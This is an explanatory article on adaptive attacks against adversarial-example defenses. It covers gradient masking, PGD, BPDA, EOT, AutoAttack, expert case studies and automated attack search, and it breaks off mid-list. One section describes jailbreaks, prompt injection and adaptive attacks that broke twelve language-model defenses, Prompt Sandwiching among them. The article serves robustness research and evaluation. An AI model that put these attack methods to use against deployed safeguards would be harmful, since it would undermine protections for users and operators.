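# Can automation replace insight-driven adaptive attacks on adversarial defenses?

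## What is an adaptive attack, and why does judging a defense depend on one?

In machine learning, an adaptive attack is an attempt to defeat a particular defense by someone who knows how it works. A defense is a model, or a component added to one, that is meant to keep working when an adversary chooses its inputs. Researchers have built defenses for image classifiers since the mid-2010s and, more recently, for language models. They judge a defense by attacking it, so a claim of robustness is only as good as the strongest attack used to test it. For about a decade, the most important attacks came from experts who studied one defense at a time and worked out why the usual methods failed on it. Programs can now do some of that work, and researchers disagree about how much more will be automated.

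### Adversarial examples and the rules of a test

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered an explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker changes every value by a small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, the total shifts by εmn, where n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so changes too small to notice can add up to a large shift. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that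 neural networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work on them.

Whether an attack counts depends on the threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change. The attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 set of guidelines by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, follows a rule from cryptography in assuming that the attacker knows the whole design except for secrets the defender can easily replace, such as fresh random numbers. A test is called white-box when the attacker can see everything inside the model. The threat model usually limits changes to an image by capping how far any single pixel value may move. Pixel values are commonly stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the usual cap of 8/255 allows a move of at most 8 steps. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public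 leaderboard of defenses, applies that cap to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and a cap of 4/255 to the larger images of ImageNet. The cap should be small enough that the correct label stays the same.

Strictly, robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier gets right under every permitted change. Nobody can compute this for a network of useful size, so researchers run an attack and measure the share of inputs the classifier still gets right, which gives an upper bound on the true figure. Researchers working on language models more often report the attack success rate, the share of attempts or test cases in which the attack achieves its goal.

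### Projected gradient descent

Most attacks on image classifiers build on projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to attack networks and to train them. It needs a loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and the gradient of that loss, which gives for each pixel value the direction that raises the loss. The attack then runs as follows:

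1. Pick a random starting point within the permitted distance of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move each value by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has gone past the cap.
5. Repeat from step 2, often hundreds of times, and check whether the model now gives a wrong answer.

In symbols, with $x_t$ the image after $t$ steps, $y$ the correct label, $L$ the loss and $\alpha$ the step size:

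$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big)$$

Proj denotes the pulling back in step 4. Goodfellow's earlier method takes a single step of this kind, as large as the cap allows.

Mądry and colleagues had some reason to think that PGD was close to the best an attacker could do with gradients. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They also used adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples generated during training, in this case by PGD, and reached 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Both results came from networks whose gradients helped an attacker find adversarial examples, which was not true of many later defenses.

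### Gradient masking

A model's gradients can become useless to an attacker even though the model still makes the same mistakes. Croce and Hein (2020) give a simple example in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Multiplying all of a classifier's output scores by a large constant doesn't change its decision on any image, but it pushes the classifier's confidence so close to 100% that the computer rounds the gradient of the usual loss to zero. In one published CIFAR-10 defense, they found that the gradient was zero at almost every pixel value, and PGD made no progress. Dividing the scores by a constant was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of the defense's robustness.

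*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) named this gradient masking and demonstrated a way around it. An attacker can query the defended model, train a substitute on its outputs, find adversarial examples for the substitute, and use them against the original. This worked against defensive distillation, a defense on which the direct one-step attack had failed.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, supplied the two remedies that have since become standard. One is for defenses with a step that has no usable derivative. Suppose a defense cleans up the image with some function $g$ before passing it to an ordinary classifier $f$. The model computes its answer by running forward through $g$ and then $f$; to get the gradient, the attacker's software runs backward through the same steps and gets stuck at $g$. The remedy,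 Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), leaves the forward run alone and puts a smooth stand-in for $g$ on the backward run only. Since the cleaned image closely resembles the original, the stand-in can often be the function that changes nothing at all:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

Each gradient is then slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps, but it still succeeds. Against some defenses, using the stand-in on the forward run as well made the attack much weaker or completely ineffective.

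The other remedy is for defenses that randomly transform each image before classifying it. A gradient from one random draw is a poor guide to the next draw. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages the gradients from many draws $t_1, \dots, t_n$ and follows the average:

$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_t[f(t(x))] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

Masking can often be detected. If the attacker may change an image without limit, true robust accuracy must be zero, because the attacker could replace the image with a different picture. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of adversarial examples in voting, reports a network that kept 16% accuracy under an iterative attack with a cap of 255/255, the full pixel range. Such a result suggests that the attack is failing and is not evidence that the network is robust.

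### What makes an attack adaptive

An adaptive attack is one designed after the defense is fixed, with knowledge of how it works. Using tools such as PGD, BPDA or EOT does not by itself make an attack adaptive, and the same code can be adaptive against one defense but not another. Researchers developed existing attacks and their default settings against earlier defenses, so a new defense may stop them for reasons unrelated to robustness. The 2019 guidelines call surviving such attacks "necessary but not sufficient".

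A defense can stop nearly every attack that ignores it and still fail against an adaptive one, as Carlini and Wagner (2017) showed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. They tested a detector on images of handwritten digits. The detector, a second network trained to tell altered images from genuine ones, caught 98% of the adversarial examples from an attacker who did not know it was there. Carlini and Wagner then combined the classifier and the detector into a single function with one extra class, "adversarial", and ran their usual attack on that function. The attack succeeded every time, with changes to the images only about 10% larger than an unprotected network required. Both tests used the same search algorithm but aimed it at different functions.

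They broke ten detectors in that paper. The following year, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They defeated six of those completely and one in part. Adversarial training was among the defenses whose claims held up. Defense builders responded, and by 2020 nearly all of them were reporting their own adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still defeated thirteen more defenses in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, although nearly all of these had come with such tests. Often the builders had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without considering how to change it for the new one. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. By 2025, later analysis had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed, published defenses to be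 ineffective, according to Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) in *AutoAdvExBench*, a test of whether language models can break defenses unaided.

Defenses that appear robust still fail under adaptive attacks, despite earlier warnings. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found severe gradient masking in a recent defense and used standard adaptive techniques to reduce its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%. Experts also make mistakes in these evaluations. An earlier version of their analysis had a bug that let the attack make changes ten times larger than the defense's threat model allowed, and they had to correct it.

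We can't calculate a failure rate from thirty-odd failures, because attackers choose which defenses to attack. The number is also small compared with the literature. Carlini and Rando's group searched a decade of papers for defenses to test and found 1,652 candidates before checking them by hand. Outside experts have probably never attacked most proposed defenses.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

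Attackers also search for inputs that make language models misbehave. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in an email, a web page or other data the model reads, and the model follows them instead of the user's. This search is messier than the search for adversarial images. Text is discrete, so an attacker can't change it smoothly along a gradient, and the input need not stay close to any original. Unlike adversarial pixels, jailbreaks are often something people find by creative trial and error.

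In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that language-model defenses are tested less well than image-classification defenses were ten years earlier. They found that builders mostly ran fixed collections of old attack prompts, or general-purpose search algorithms with small computing budgets and no changes to suit the defense. By adapting their own attacks, Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defenses, most with success rates above 90%, where the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. One of the twelve, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model does not lose track of it. A benchmark's stock attacks succeeded against this defense as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

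### Running an attack and designing one

Attacks on adversarial defenses have always been partly automated, because code computes the pixel changes. Nasr and colleagues point out that in most of computer security, people find the attack with help from tools, whereas with adversarial examples, a person wrote code and the code carried out the attack. The person still had to design that attack, which meant reading the defense, working out why PGD failed on it, choosing a new loss or a substitute for a step that got in the attack's way, and programming the result. Not all of this work required insight. Athalye and his co-authors spent five times as long re-implementing the 2018 defenses as they spent evaluating them. The dispute is over automating the design work, and the automated attackers now available, meaning programs that attack a defense without an expert adapting them, do different amounts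 of it.

A fixed attack suite runs the same attacks, unchanged, on every defense. The best known is AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, which combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a third gradient-based attack that looks for the smallest successful change to the input, and a fourth attack that uses no gradients. The user has nothing to tune. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimal test for new defenses and did not claim it was the ultimate attack. It remains a popular way to evaluate defenses, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) relies on it.

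An attack search makes some of an attack's design choices separately for each defense. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) sorted the parts of experts' published attacks into attack algorithms, loss functions and ways of altering the network, such as BPDA. Their program tries combinations of these parts on each defense and keeps what works. Experts still have to supply the parts, and the researchers said they were automating some of the process and leaving the invention of new attacks to people.

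An attack-writing agent is a language model that can write attack code, run it, and revise it based on the result, so it isn't limited to such a list. In *AutoAdvExBench*, the agent gets a paper describing a defense and the defense's code. In *Claudini* (2026), it gets a library of more than thirty earlier attacks on language models and tries to write a better one. The agent writes the algorithm that searches for jailbreak prompts, whereas in an older line of work the language model composes the prompts itself.

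The hope expressed in *Claudini* is that automated adaptive attacks will become the minimum test that any new defense must pass. One objection is that breaking a defense requires an insight specific to it, which no collection of earlier attacks contains. Another is that builders will fit their defenses to whichever automated attacker becomes standard, and end up robust to little else. A third, which applies to attacks by both experts and programs, is that surviving an attack gives only an upper bound on robustness.

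## What does the expert's insight consist of?

Researchers who break a defense usually publish the attack that worked but not how they found it. In a 2020 study of thirteen defenses, Tramèr and colleagues also recorded what they suspected after reading each paper, what they tried and which attempts failed. They concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", but their record suggests that a program could do a good deal of what they did.

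### The thirteen defenses

The team chose defenses that had passed peer review at one of three leading machine-learning conferences. When two defenses relied on the same idea or seemed likely to fail in the same situations, the team included only one. They reported on every defense they chose. Twelve of the thirteen groups that built the defenses replied, and all twelve confirmed that the attacks worked.

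The team began each attack by reading the paper for reasons why its tests might have missed something, and then read the source code. Often the first clue was a result that made no sense. In one paper, two loss functions that normally give results within a few percentage points of each other had success rates of 8.5% and 32%. In the code, the team found that the defense's custom version of PGD left out the step that takes the sign of the gradient. Once they had a hypothesis, they built a loss suited to gradient descent, chose an algorithm to optimize it, ran the attack, and revised it based on what went wrong.

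Six themes recurred. The table shows how many of the thirteen defenses illustrated each one.

| Theme | Defenses |
| --- | --- |
| Attack the whole defense, or a function close to it | 7 |
| Find the parts of the defense that matter and target those | 6 |
| Change the objective so that the attack becomes simpler | 6 |
| Use a loss that rises only when the attack gets closer to succeeding | 5 |
| Try different algorithms and settings for optimizing the loss | 5 |
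| When combining a defense with adversarial training, train against a strong adaptive attack | 3 |

The team put simplicity above all six. They kept each attack as close to plain gradient descent as they could, because it is easier to work out why a simple attack has failed.

### k-Winners-Take-All

This defense keeps the k largest outputs of a neural network layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, making the network's scores jump. The builders wanted these jumps because they make gradients useless to an attacker. On CIFAR-10, with changes to the image capped at the usual 8/255, they claimed 13.1% robust accuracy for an ordinary network and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one.

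Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps, where the defense's builders had used 40. The loss swung up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. So they plotted how the network's scores changed as they moved up to 0.1% away from an image in a random direction. The plot showed flat stretches separated by sudden jumps. The gradient at any point describes only the stretch around that point, not what lies beyond the next jump.

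This suggested measuring the slope over a wider region. At each step of the new attack, they made 20,000 noisy copies of the image, computed the gradient for every copy and averaged the results. Leaving out a constant factor, the averaged gradient was

$$g(x) \propto \sum_{j=1}^{M/2}\big[\nabla_x L(x+\delta_j, y) + \nabla_x L(x-\delta_j, y)\big], \qquad M = 20{,}000$$

where each $\delta_j$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255. After 100 steps, robust accuracy was 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training alone gives the same kind of network more than 40%, so the defense had made it weaker.

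The attack needs two million gradients per image, but it uses no new technique. It averages gradients as expectation over transformation (EOT) does, but on a network that uses no randomness. The experts contributed the plot and their interpretation of it.

### The Odds are Odd

The second case is a detector built on the assumption that random noise disturbs an adversarial example more than it disturbs an ordinary image. The detector works on logits, the raw scores a classifier gives to each class before turning them into probabilities. When the classifier assigns image $x$ to class $y$, the detector adds random noise $\delta$ to the image many times and measures how much the gap between the logits for $y$ and each other class $i$ changes on average. If the change is too large for any class, it rejects the image. The builders claimed a detection rate of 71.4%. They had also tried PGD combined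 with EOT, the standard attack on randomized defenses, and it had mostly failed.

Nothing in the published results looked suspicious, so Tramèr and colleagues took the formula apart. Writing $z(x)_i$ for the logit of class $i$, they split the detector's statistic into two terms:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[z(x+\delta)_i - z(x+\delta)_y\big]}_{s_1} \; + \; \underbrace{z(x)_y - z(x)_i}_{s_2}$$

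The term $s_1$ is large when noise often flips the classifier's answer, and $s_2$ is large when the classifier is very confident. For an ordinary image the two roughly cancel out.

Each of the known attacks leaves one of these terms too large. PGD maximizes the loss, which produces abnormally confident wrong answers, so $s_2$ is too large. Some other attacks look for the smallest change that works, so they stop just past the boundary between two classes. A little noise is enough to flip the answer there, so $s_1$ is too large. Adding EOT to PGD lowers $s_1$, but $s_2$ remains too large.

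To get past the detector, an adversarial example has to resist noise about as well as an ordinary image does, with about the same confidence. The team found a direct way to arrange this. They took a genuine image $x_t$ from another class and altered the image under attack until its logits matched, by minimizing

$$\lVert z(x') - z(x_t) \rVert_2^2$$

This fooled the classifier every time. The detector caught 17% of the attacks when it used one source of noise and 10% when it used ten. When the team applied EOT to the new objective, the detector caught none, even though it rejects some ordinary images by mistake. EOT had failed for the builders because they had combined it with the wrong objective.

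Another group had independently published a very similar attack in 2019, so more than one team of experts could reach this insight. But Tramèr's team expected that matching logits would probably fail if the detector were protecting an adversarially trained classifier.

### Breaks that took one line of code

Other breaks depended on a software detail. One of the thirteen defenses combined many networks, each trained on a different two-way split of the classes, as in an error-correcting code. Its builders reported 57% robust accuracy with pixel changes capped at roughly the usual limit, and nearly 40% with a cap of half the full pixel range, which lets an attacker turn any picture plain gray. They took their graph of these results as evidence that the defense did not mask gradients, but Tramèr and colleagues saw it as a sign that it did.

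In the code, they found a chain of operations that amounted to computing log(exp(y)). Mathematically this returns y unchanged, but a computer's limited precision makes the gradients unstable. They removed the redundant operations and switched to a loss that handles rounding better, which brought robust accuracy below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five random starts for each, which brought robust accuracy below 5%.

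Sabre, a defense accepted at a leading security conference in 2024, filters an image before classifying it. Its reported attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was only 11%. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, noticed that the filter already had usable gradients, but the evaluation code had replaced them with BPDA's crude approximation. He changed one line to remove BPDA, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%.

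The builders released three more versions of the defense, and Carlini broke each with another one-line edit. For the second version, he added BPDA to the attack because the builders had put in a rounding step whose gradient pointed away from the adversarial examples. For the third, he switched off a different rounding step while the attack ran. For the fourth, he reversed the direction of PGD's steps, which reduced accuracy to 4%. Using BPDA made the attack fail on one version and work on the next, so a rule like "always use BPDA" would not have broken both.

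The builders replied that they had taken "adaptive" to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each image, and had left attacks designed against Sabre for future work.

### The parts of an insight

Some of the work in these breaks was only tuning. One of the thirteen defenses, a group of networks trained to differ from one another, had a claimed robust accuracy of 48%. Tripling PGD's step size lowered that to 26%. With 50 steps it fell to 20%, with 250 steps to 10%, and with three repetitions to 7%. A second known algorithm, which starts from a heavily distorted image and works back toward the original, lowered it to 0%. A program could do all of this by trying settings in order. The remaining work has four parts: diagnosing why an attack fails, choosing what to optimize, finding the component that matters, and making the code work.

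#### Diagnosing the failure

Programs can already do part of the diagnosis. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) turned six common diagnoses into automatic checks and paired each with a remedy. One check detects gradients that are zero or that the software can't compute. Another measures how much the loss varies when the image changes slightly, and a third tests whether the attack was still making progress when it stopped.

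On k-Winners-Take-All, the checks detected an unstable loss and an attack that had not finished. They also showed that the attack had found some adversarial examples and discarded them. Pintor and colleagues averaged gradients over noise, added steps and kept the best result, which lowered the measured robust accuracy from 67% to 9%. The check for an unstable loss detects much the same thing that Tramèr's team saw in their plot. But Pintor and colleagues designed the check after Tramèr's team had broken the defense, and they chose to test defenses whose flaws were already public.

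The last of their checks runs an attack with no limit on the changes to the input and flags the defense if the attack still fails. It flagged all six of the recent defenses the team tried it on, most of them from the RobustBench leaderboard. The published robustness figures for these defenses may be too high, but nobody has followed up with an attack that shows this.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, tested attacks by planting adversarial examples for them to find. Their test works as follows:

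1. Take one image and make two sets of altered copies, one with changes well inside the permitted limit and one with changes exactly at the limit.
2. Keep the whole defended network except its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer to tell the two sets apart, and skip the image if it can't do so perfectly.
4. Run the original attack on the modified network.

Every copy at the limit is now an adversarial example, so a sound attack should find one. The test flagged eleven of thirteen published evaluations that turned out to be flawed. (Their thirteen defenses overlap only partly with those of 2020.)

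One of the eleven belonged to a defense that nobody had yet broken. The program revealed a problem when the original attack found the planted examples only 4% of the time, and the team then inspected the code to find the cause. It was a setting that let part of the network change while the attack was running. After the team fixed it and ran PGD for longer, robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

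A program might also skip the diagnosis. An expert wants to know why an attack fails because that narrows down what to try next. If each attempt takes little compute, a program can try many fixes without knowing which fault each one corrects.

#### Choosing what to optimize

The attack's objective is harder to search for. Some objectives recur, and a program could try those from a list. Matching an image's internal representation to that of another image was a published technique by 2016, and Tramèr's team used versions of it against more than one defense. A program with that objective on its list could have beaten the defense in "The Odds are Odd" without splitting the defense's statistic in two.

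Other objectives come from understanding how a particular defense processes its input. One of the thirteen defenses had a separate detector for each class and consulted only the one for the class the classifier chose. The builders' adaptive attack tried to raise the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors, so it used much of the permitted change to the input on detectors that didn't affect the decision. Tramèr and colleagues, who had at first expected this defense to hold, picked one wrong class at a time, made the classifier choose it, and then raised only that class's detector score. Robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. Writing this objective requires understanding how the defense reaches its decision and noticing that the old objective targets something else. Pintor and colleagues could detect when an attack did not fit its defense, but they called the repair "a non-trivial step to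 automate".

#### Finding the component that matters

Trial and error works better for this part. One defense summed four quantities for each class. The team compared the four and found that only one varied much between classes. Attacking that one alone brought the classifier's accuracy below 5%. A program can make the same comparison, or remove each component in turn and rerun the attack. It could find the first and third Sabre breaks this way, since each consisted of bypassing one operation.

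Research code is not divided into labeled components, so someone or something has to identify a component before a program can try removing it. In the error-correcting defense, the operations that together computed log(exp(y)) belonged to different stages of the calculation, and each had an ordinary purpose.

#### Making the code work

Attack code can fail for reasons unrelated to the defense. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD implementations in the four most widely used attack libraries returned the last image they had tried, even when an earlier one had fooled the model. Four years later, in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) still warned that many assessments relied on unverified implementations and mismatched models.

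A short wrapper program fixes the fault in PGD automatically. Automatic tests fail to detect other bugs. Zimmermann's team missed one in which the attack was correct, but the evaluation gave it the classifier's predictions instead of the true labels. On images the classifier already got wrong, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake.

### Does it follow that a program must fail?

Tramèr and colleagues reached their conclusion because no single attack would have broken all thirteen defenses. They added that AutoAttack had only partly succeeded against two of the four defenses that both teams had tested. It also could not be applied directly to detectors. This is good evidence that running the same attacks on every defense is not enough. But we can infer little from it about a program that adapts its attack to each defense, because Tramèr and colleagues did not test one. They may have meant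 their conclusion to apply only to fixed suites of attacks. Their February 2020 abstract did not mention automation, and the later version, which does, uses AutoAttack as its example.

They also left out defenses that they expected to fail in the same way as one already chosen, which made it less likely that a single attack would break all thirteen. Even so, Carlini wrote of the same thirteen in *Are adversarial example defenses improving* that defenses were "failing in just the same way as before".

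Another of the study's findings counts against its own conclusion. The team reported that the technical tools for testing defenses properly already existed, and that the builders' problem was one of method. If so, the experts mostly selected, combined and tuned known tools. The attack search of Yao and colleagues also chooses among known parts and checks the result.

Tramèr's team also offered an informal "no-free-lunch theorem": for any proposed attack, someone can build a non-robust defense that stops it. This is a sound reason not to reuse old attacks as templates. But an adaptive attacker sees the defense first and has to beat only that one. In a February 2025 podcast interview, Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, Carlini said it would be hard to write one attack that worked against every possible defense, but that he only has to think about the defense in front of him. A program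 that receives the defense before choosing its attack has the same advantage.

The theorem also applies to an attack search, because the search is fixed in advance and a builder could design a weak defense around its blind spots. This would be a real problem if everyone relied on one search. However, a builder could do the same to an expert who has a week to spare and a limited stock of ideas.

Tramèr's team concluded in 2020 that no automated tool will be able to evaluate a defense "comprehensively". Experts do not meet that standard either. After reducing the defense with one detector per class to 11%, the team gave reasons to think little more was possible, but acknowledged that their evidence was empirical. Zimmermann and colleagues later found four defenses for which even the successful attack failed their planted-example test. Experts had designed two of those attacks, and the other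 two came from AutoAttack.

So the thirteen breaks show that an attack has to be tailored to its defense, which is a narrower claim than the one in the abstract. They don't show whether a person has to do the tailoring.

### The case for the expert

Saying that the tools already existed is easier once someone has found the right combination. One of the thirteen defenses rejected an image if noise changed the classifier's output too much, or if turning the image into an adversarial example took too many steps. Its builders had attacked it using a sum of four loss terms. Tramèr and colleagues instead used PGD to create an image that the classifier got wrong with high confidence, then ran a binary search along the line between that image and the original for a point that passed both checks. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector caught none of the attacks. A search over standard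 losses and optimizers would not have produced this attack, because its main step, the binary search, is neither a loss nor an optimizer. But the team said that matching an internal representation was another option and that they had wanted to try something new, so the invention may not have been necessary.

The amount of computation required also favors the experts. Averaging 20,000 gradients at every step would be wasteful against most defenses. The experts could see from a plot that it was worth doing here, whereas an automated search with a limited budget might never try averaging that many.

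Part of the expert's insight is intuition, which Carlini is unusually well placed to describe. He told Cognitive Revolution that he and his co-authors had probably broken more image-classifier defenses in their papers than everyone else combined. *Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, 2020) is a full recording of him breaking a defense in about two and a half hours. He said in the interview that his first or second idea usually works against image classifiers, and that if the first five or ten fail, he seldom finds one that works. He pointed out that he picks defenses that look odd to him, which raises his success rate, but he still works differently from a program that needs thousands of trials.

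The expert could not say exactly how he attacks a defense. He starts from what "feels like it should be true" and works out the details afterwards. If the skill can't be put into words, nobody can write it down as a set of rules. This is probably the best reason to doubt that a hand-built search will ever match a good expert.

Carlini's account of where his intuition comes from is less discouraging for automation. He attributed it to practice, saying that after seeing many defenses fail, "you pattern match to the next closest thing". He said that when he broke one defense in an hour or two, he was not developing new science, only asking which known pattern it fell into. A system can learn to match new cases to old ones from examples, without anyone stating the rules. An attacker's intuition also doesn't have to be reliable. Carlini said that when his is wrong, the attack doesn't work and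 he thinks of another. A program can also check its guesses by running the attack.

Carlini said the hard part for language models is finding the component that matters. When he rewrote the core of a defense in about 20 lines of clean code, the models could often find a way to get usable gradients, but they failed when given the original research code. He described the core of security as taking an ugly system that nobody understands and picking out the one part that turns out to be important, which he had already done for the models in the clean versions.

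## How far do attacks get without an expert or a language model?

Before language models could write attack code, researchers had automated attacks on image classifiers in two ways. AutoAttack (2020) runs the same four attacks on every defense. The attack search of Yao and colleagues (2021) builds a separate attack for each defense from a list of known parts. Both broke defenses that had withstood their developers' tests, without anyone first having to work out why those defenses resisted standard attacks.

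### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein traced many inflated robustness claims to attacks with badly chosen settings or an unsuitable loss. They designed the first two of their four attacks to avoid these problems.

The first attack is Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It begins with a step twice as large as the cap on pixel changes, which is enough to cross the whole permitted range. In a run of 100 steps, the program checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size in either of two cases:

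- Fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The best loss has not improved since the last check, and the program did not halve the step size at that check.

After halving its step size, the attack restarts from the best image so far, because small steps explore only the area around their starting point. Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD that use fixed step sizes. With the standard loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 of 43 networks.

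The second attack uses the same algorithm with a different loss. The standard loss, cross-entropy, depends on how confident the classifier is, which is why multiplying all the logits by a large constant can reduce its gradient to zero. Croce and Hein replaced it with the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{r - c}{s_1 - s_3}$$

Here $c$ is the logit of the correct class, $r$ is the highest logit of any wrong class, and $s_1$ and $s_3$ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. The loss is negative while the correct class is ahead and becomes positive only when the classifier gives a wrong answer. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 doesn't change the loss, because the numerator and denominator grow by the same factor. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change it either, because the constant cancels out. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets one wrong class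 at a time, and runs it on the nine most likely wrong classes.

On the CIFAR-10 defense whose gradients had vanished in this way, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 79.67% robust accuracy, barely below the network's 81.30% accuracy on unaltered images. With the new loss, Auto-PGD reduced robust accuracy to 41.16%.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that produces a wrong answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes randomly placed squares of the image and keeps each change that moves the network's scores toward a wrong answer, for up to 5,000 queries. Croce and Hein included it because a defense can mask its gradients in ways that a better loss doesn't fix.

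One such defense was k-Winners-Take-All, whose scores jump when the image changes slightly. On a network with a claimed robust accuracy of 52.4%, FAB found no adversarial examples. The two versions of Auto-PGD reduced robust accuracy to 40% and 32%, and Square Attack reduced it to 20%. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds on it, which lowered the figure to 18.5%. That discredited the claim but still overstated the network's robustness. Square Attack alone reached 8% on a sample of 500 images when Croce and Hein gave it ten restarts and twice as many queries.

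### What AutoAttack did to published claims

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. For 48 of the 49 networks that used no randomness, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper. For the remaining one, its result was 0.03 percentage points higher than the original, which came from an attack restarted 180 times. Robust accuracy fell by more than 10 points for 13 networks, and by more than 30 for eight of those. For one classifier of handwritten digits, it fell from 64.25% to zero.

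They also tested nine randomized networks with a version of AutoAttack that averages 20 gradients at each step. Robust accuracy fell for all nine, and by more than 10 points for seven of them.

Most of these builders could have found that their defenses were weaker than reported by running a competent attack, without an expert's help. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss alone lowered robust accuracy below the published figure for 45 of the 49 networks. Adversarial training held up much better. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network fell from 47.04% to 44.04%, still higher than that of several newer defenses whose builders had claimed to improve on it.

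In *Less Is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) switched the four attacks on one at a time and confirmed that they contribute unequally. On three robust networks from the RobustBench leaderboard, the two versions of Auto-PGD found nearly every adversarial example that the full suite found. For one network, adding FAB and Square Attack increased the number of passes through the network from 1,440 to 6,683 per image but found no more adversarial examples. On a fourth network, which masked its gradients, Square Attack raised the share of broken images from 75.6% to 86.5%.

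### AutoAttack in 2025 and 2026

These results are six years old, but researchers still use the tool routinely. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) calls testing a defense with AutoAttack an "unwritten rule". RobustBench still bases its rankings on AutoAttack, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, a September 2026 paper on a new defense, describes it as the leaderboard's standard tool. Researchers also use AutoAttack to measure robustness when studying other questions. For example, *VanillaBench* (2026) uses AutoAttack scores from RobustBench to study how much ordinary accuracy robust networks lose.

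In practice, people cut AutoAttack down to save money. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and uses a quarter of the test images, which gives scores about 0.5 points higher than the leaderboard's. Results from Melis and colleagues suggest that leaving out FAB does little harm when evaluating adversarially trained networks.

Some researchers infer more from an AutoAttack score than it can support. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) argues that masked gradients are unlikely to have inflated its results, because Square Attack doesn't need gradients. That is reasonable for a form of adversarial training, but k-Winners-Take-All kept 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, so including Square Attack doesn't rule out inflated results for every defense. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024)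 applied AutoAttack to a randomized defense without realizing that it could fail there, as the software had printed only an easy-to-miss warning.

Researchers have also started choosing fixed suites automatically. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that selects attacks from a large pool and divides a computing budget among them. On 13 defenses not used in the selection, its suites matched or beat AutoAttack in most cases. Under the usual cap on how much each pixel can change, they did so on up to 10 of the 13. But the program chooses one suite for all defenses, so it doesn't adapt to any of them.

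### Searching for an attack

Yao and colleagues did adapt the attack to each defense. Their list contains three sorts of components:

- **Attack algorithms.** There are eight, including Auto-PGD, FAB, Square Attack and ordinary PGD. The program also chooses their settings, such as the number of steps and how many gradients to average.
- **Loss functions.** There are five, which the program can compute from logits or probabilities and aim at any wrong class or a particular one. One of them matches the logits of another image, the objective that beat the detector in "The Odds are Odd".
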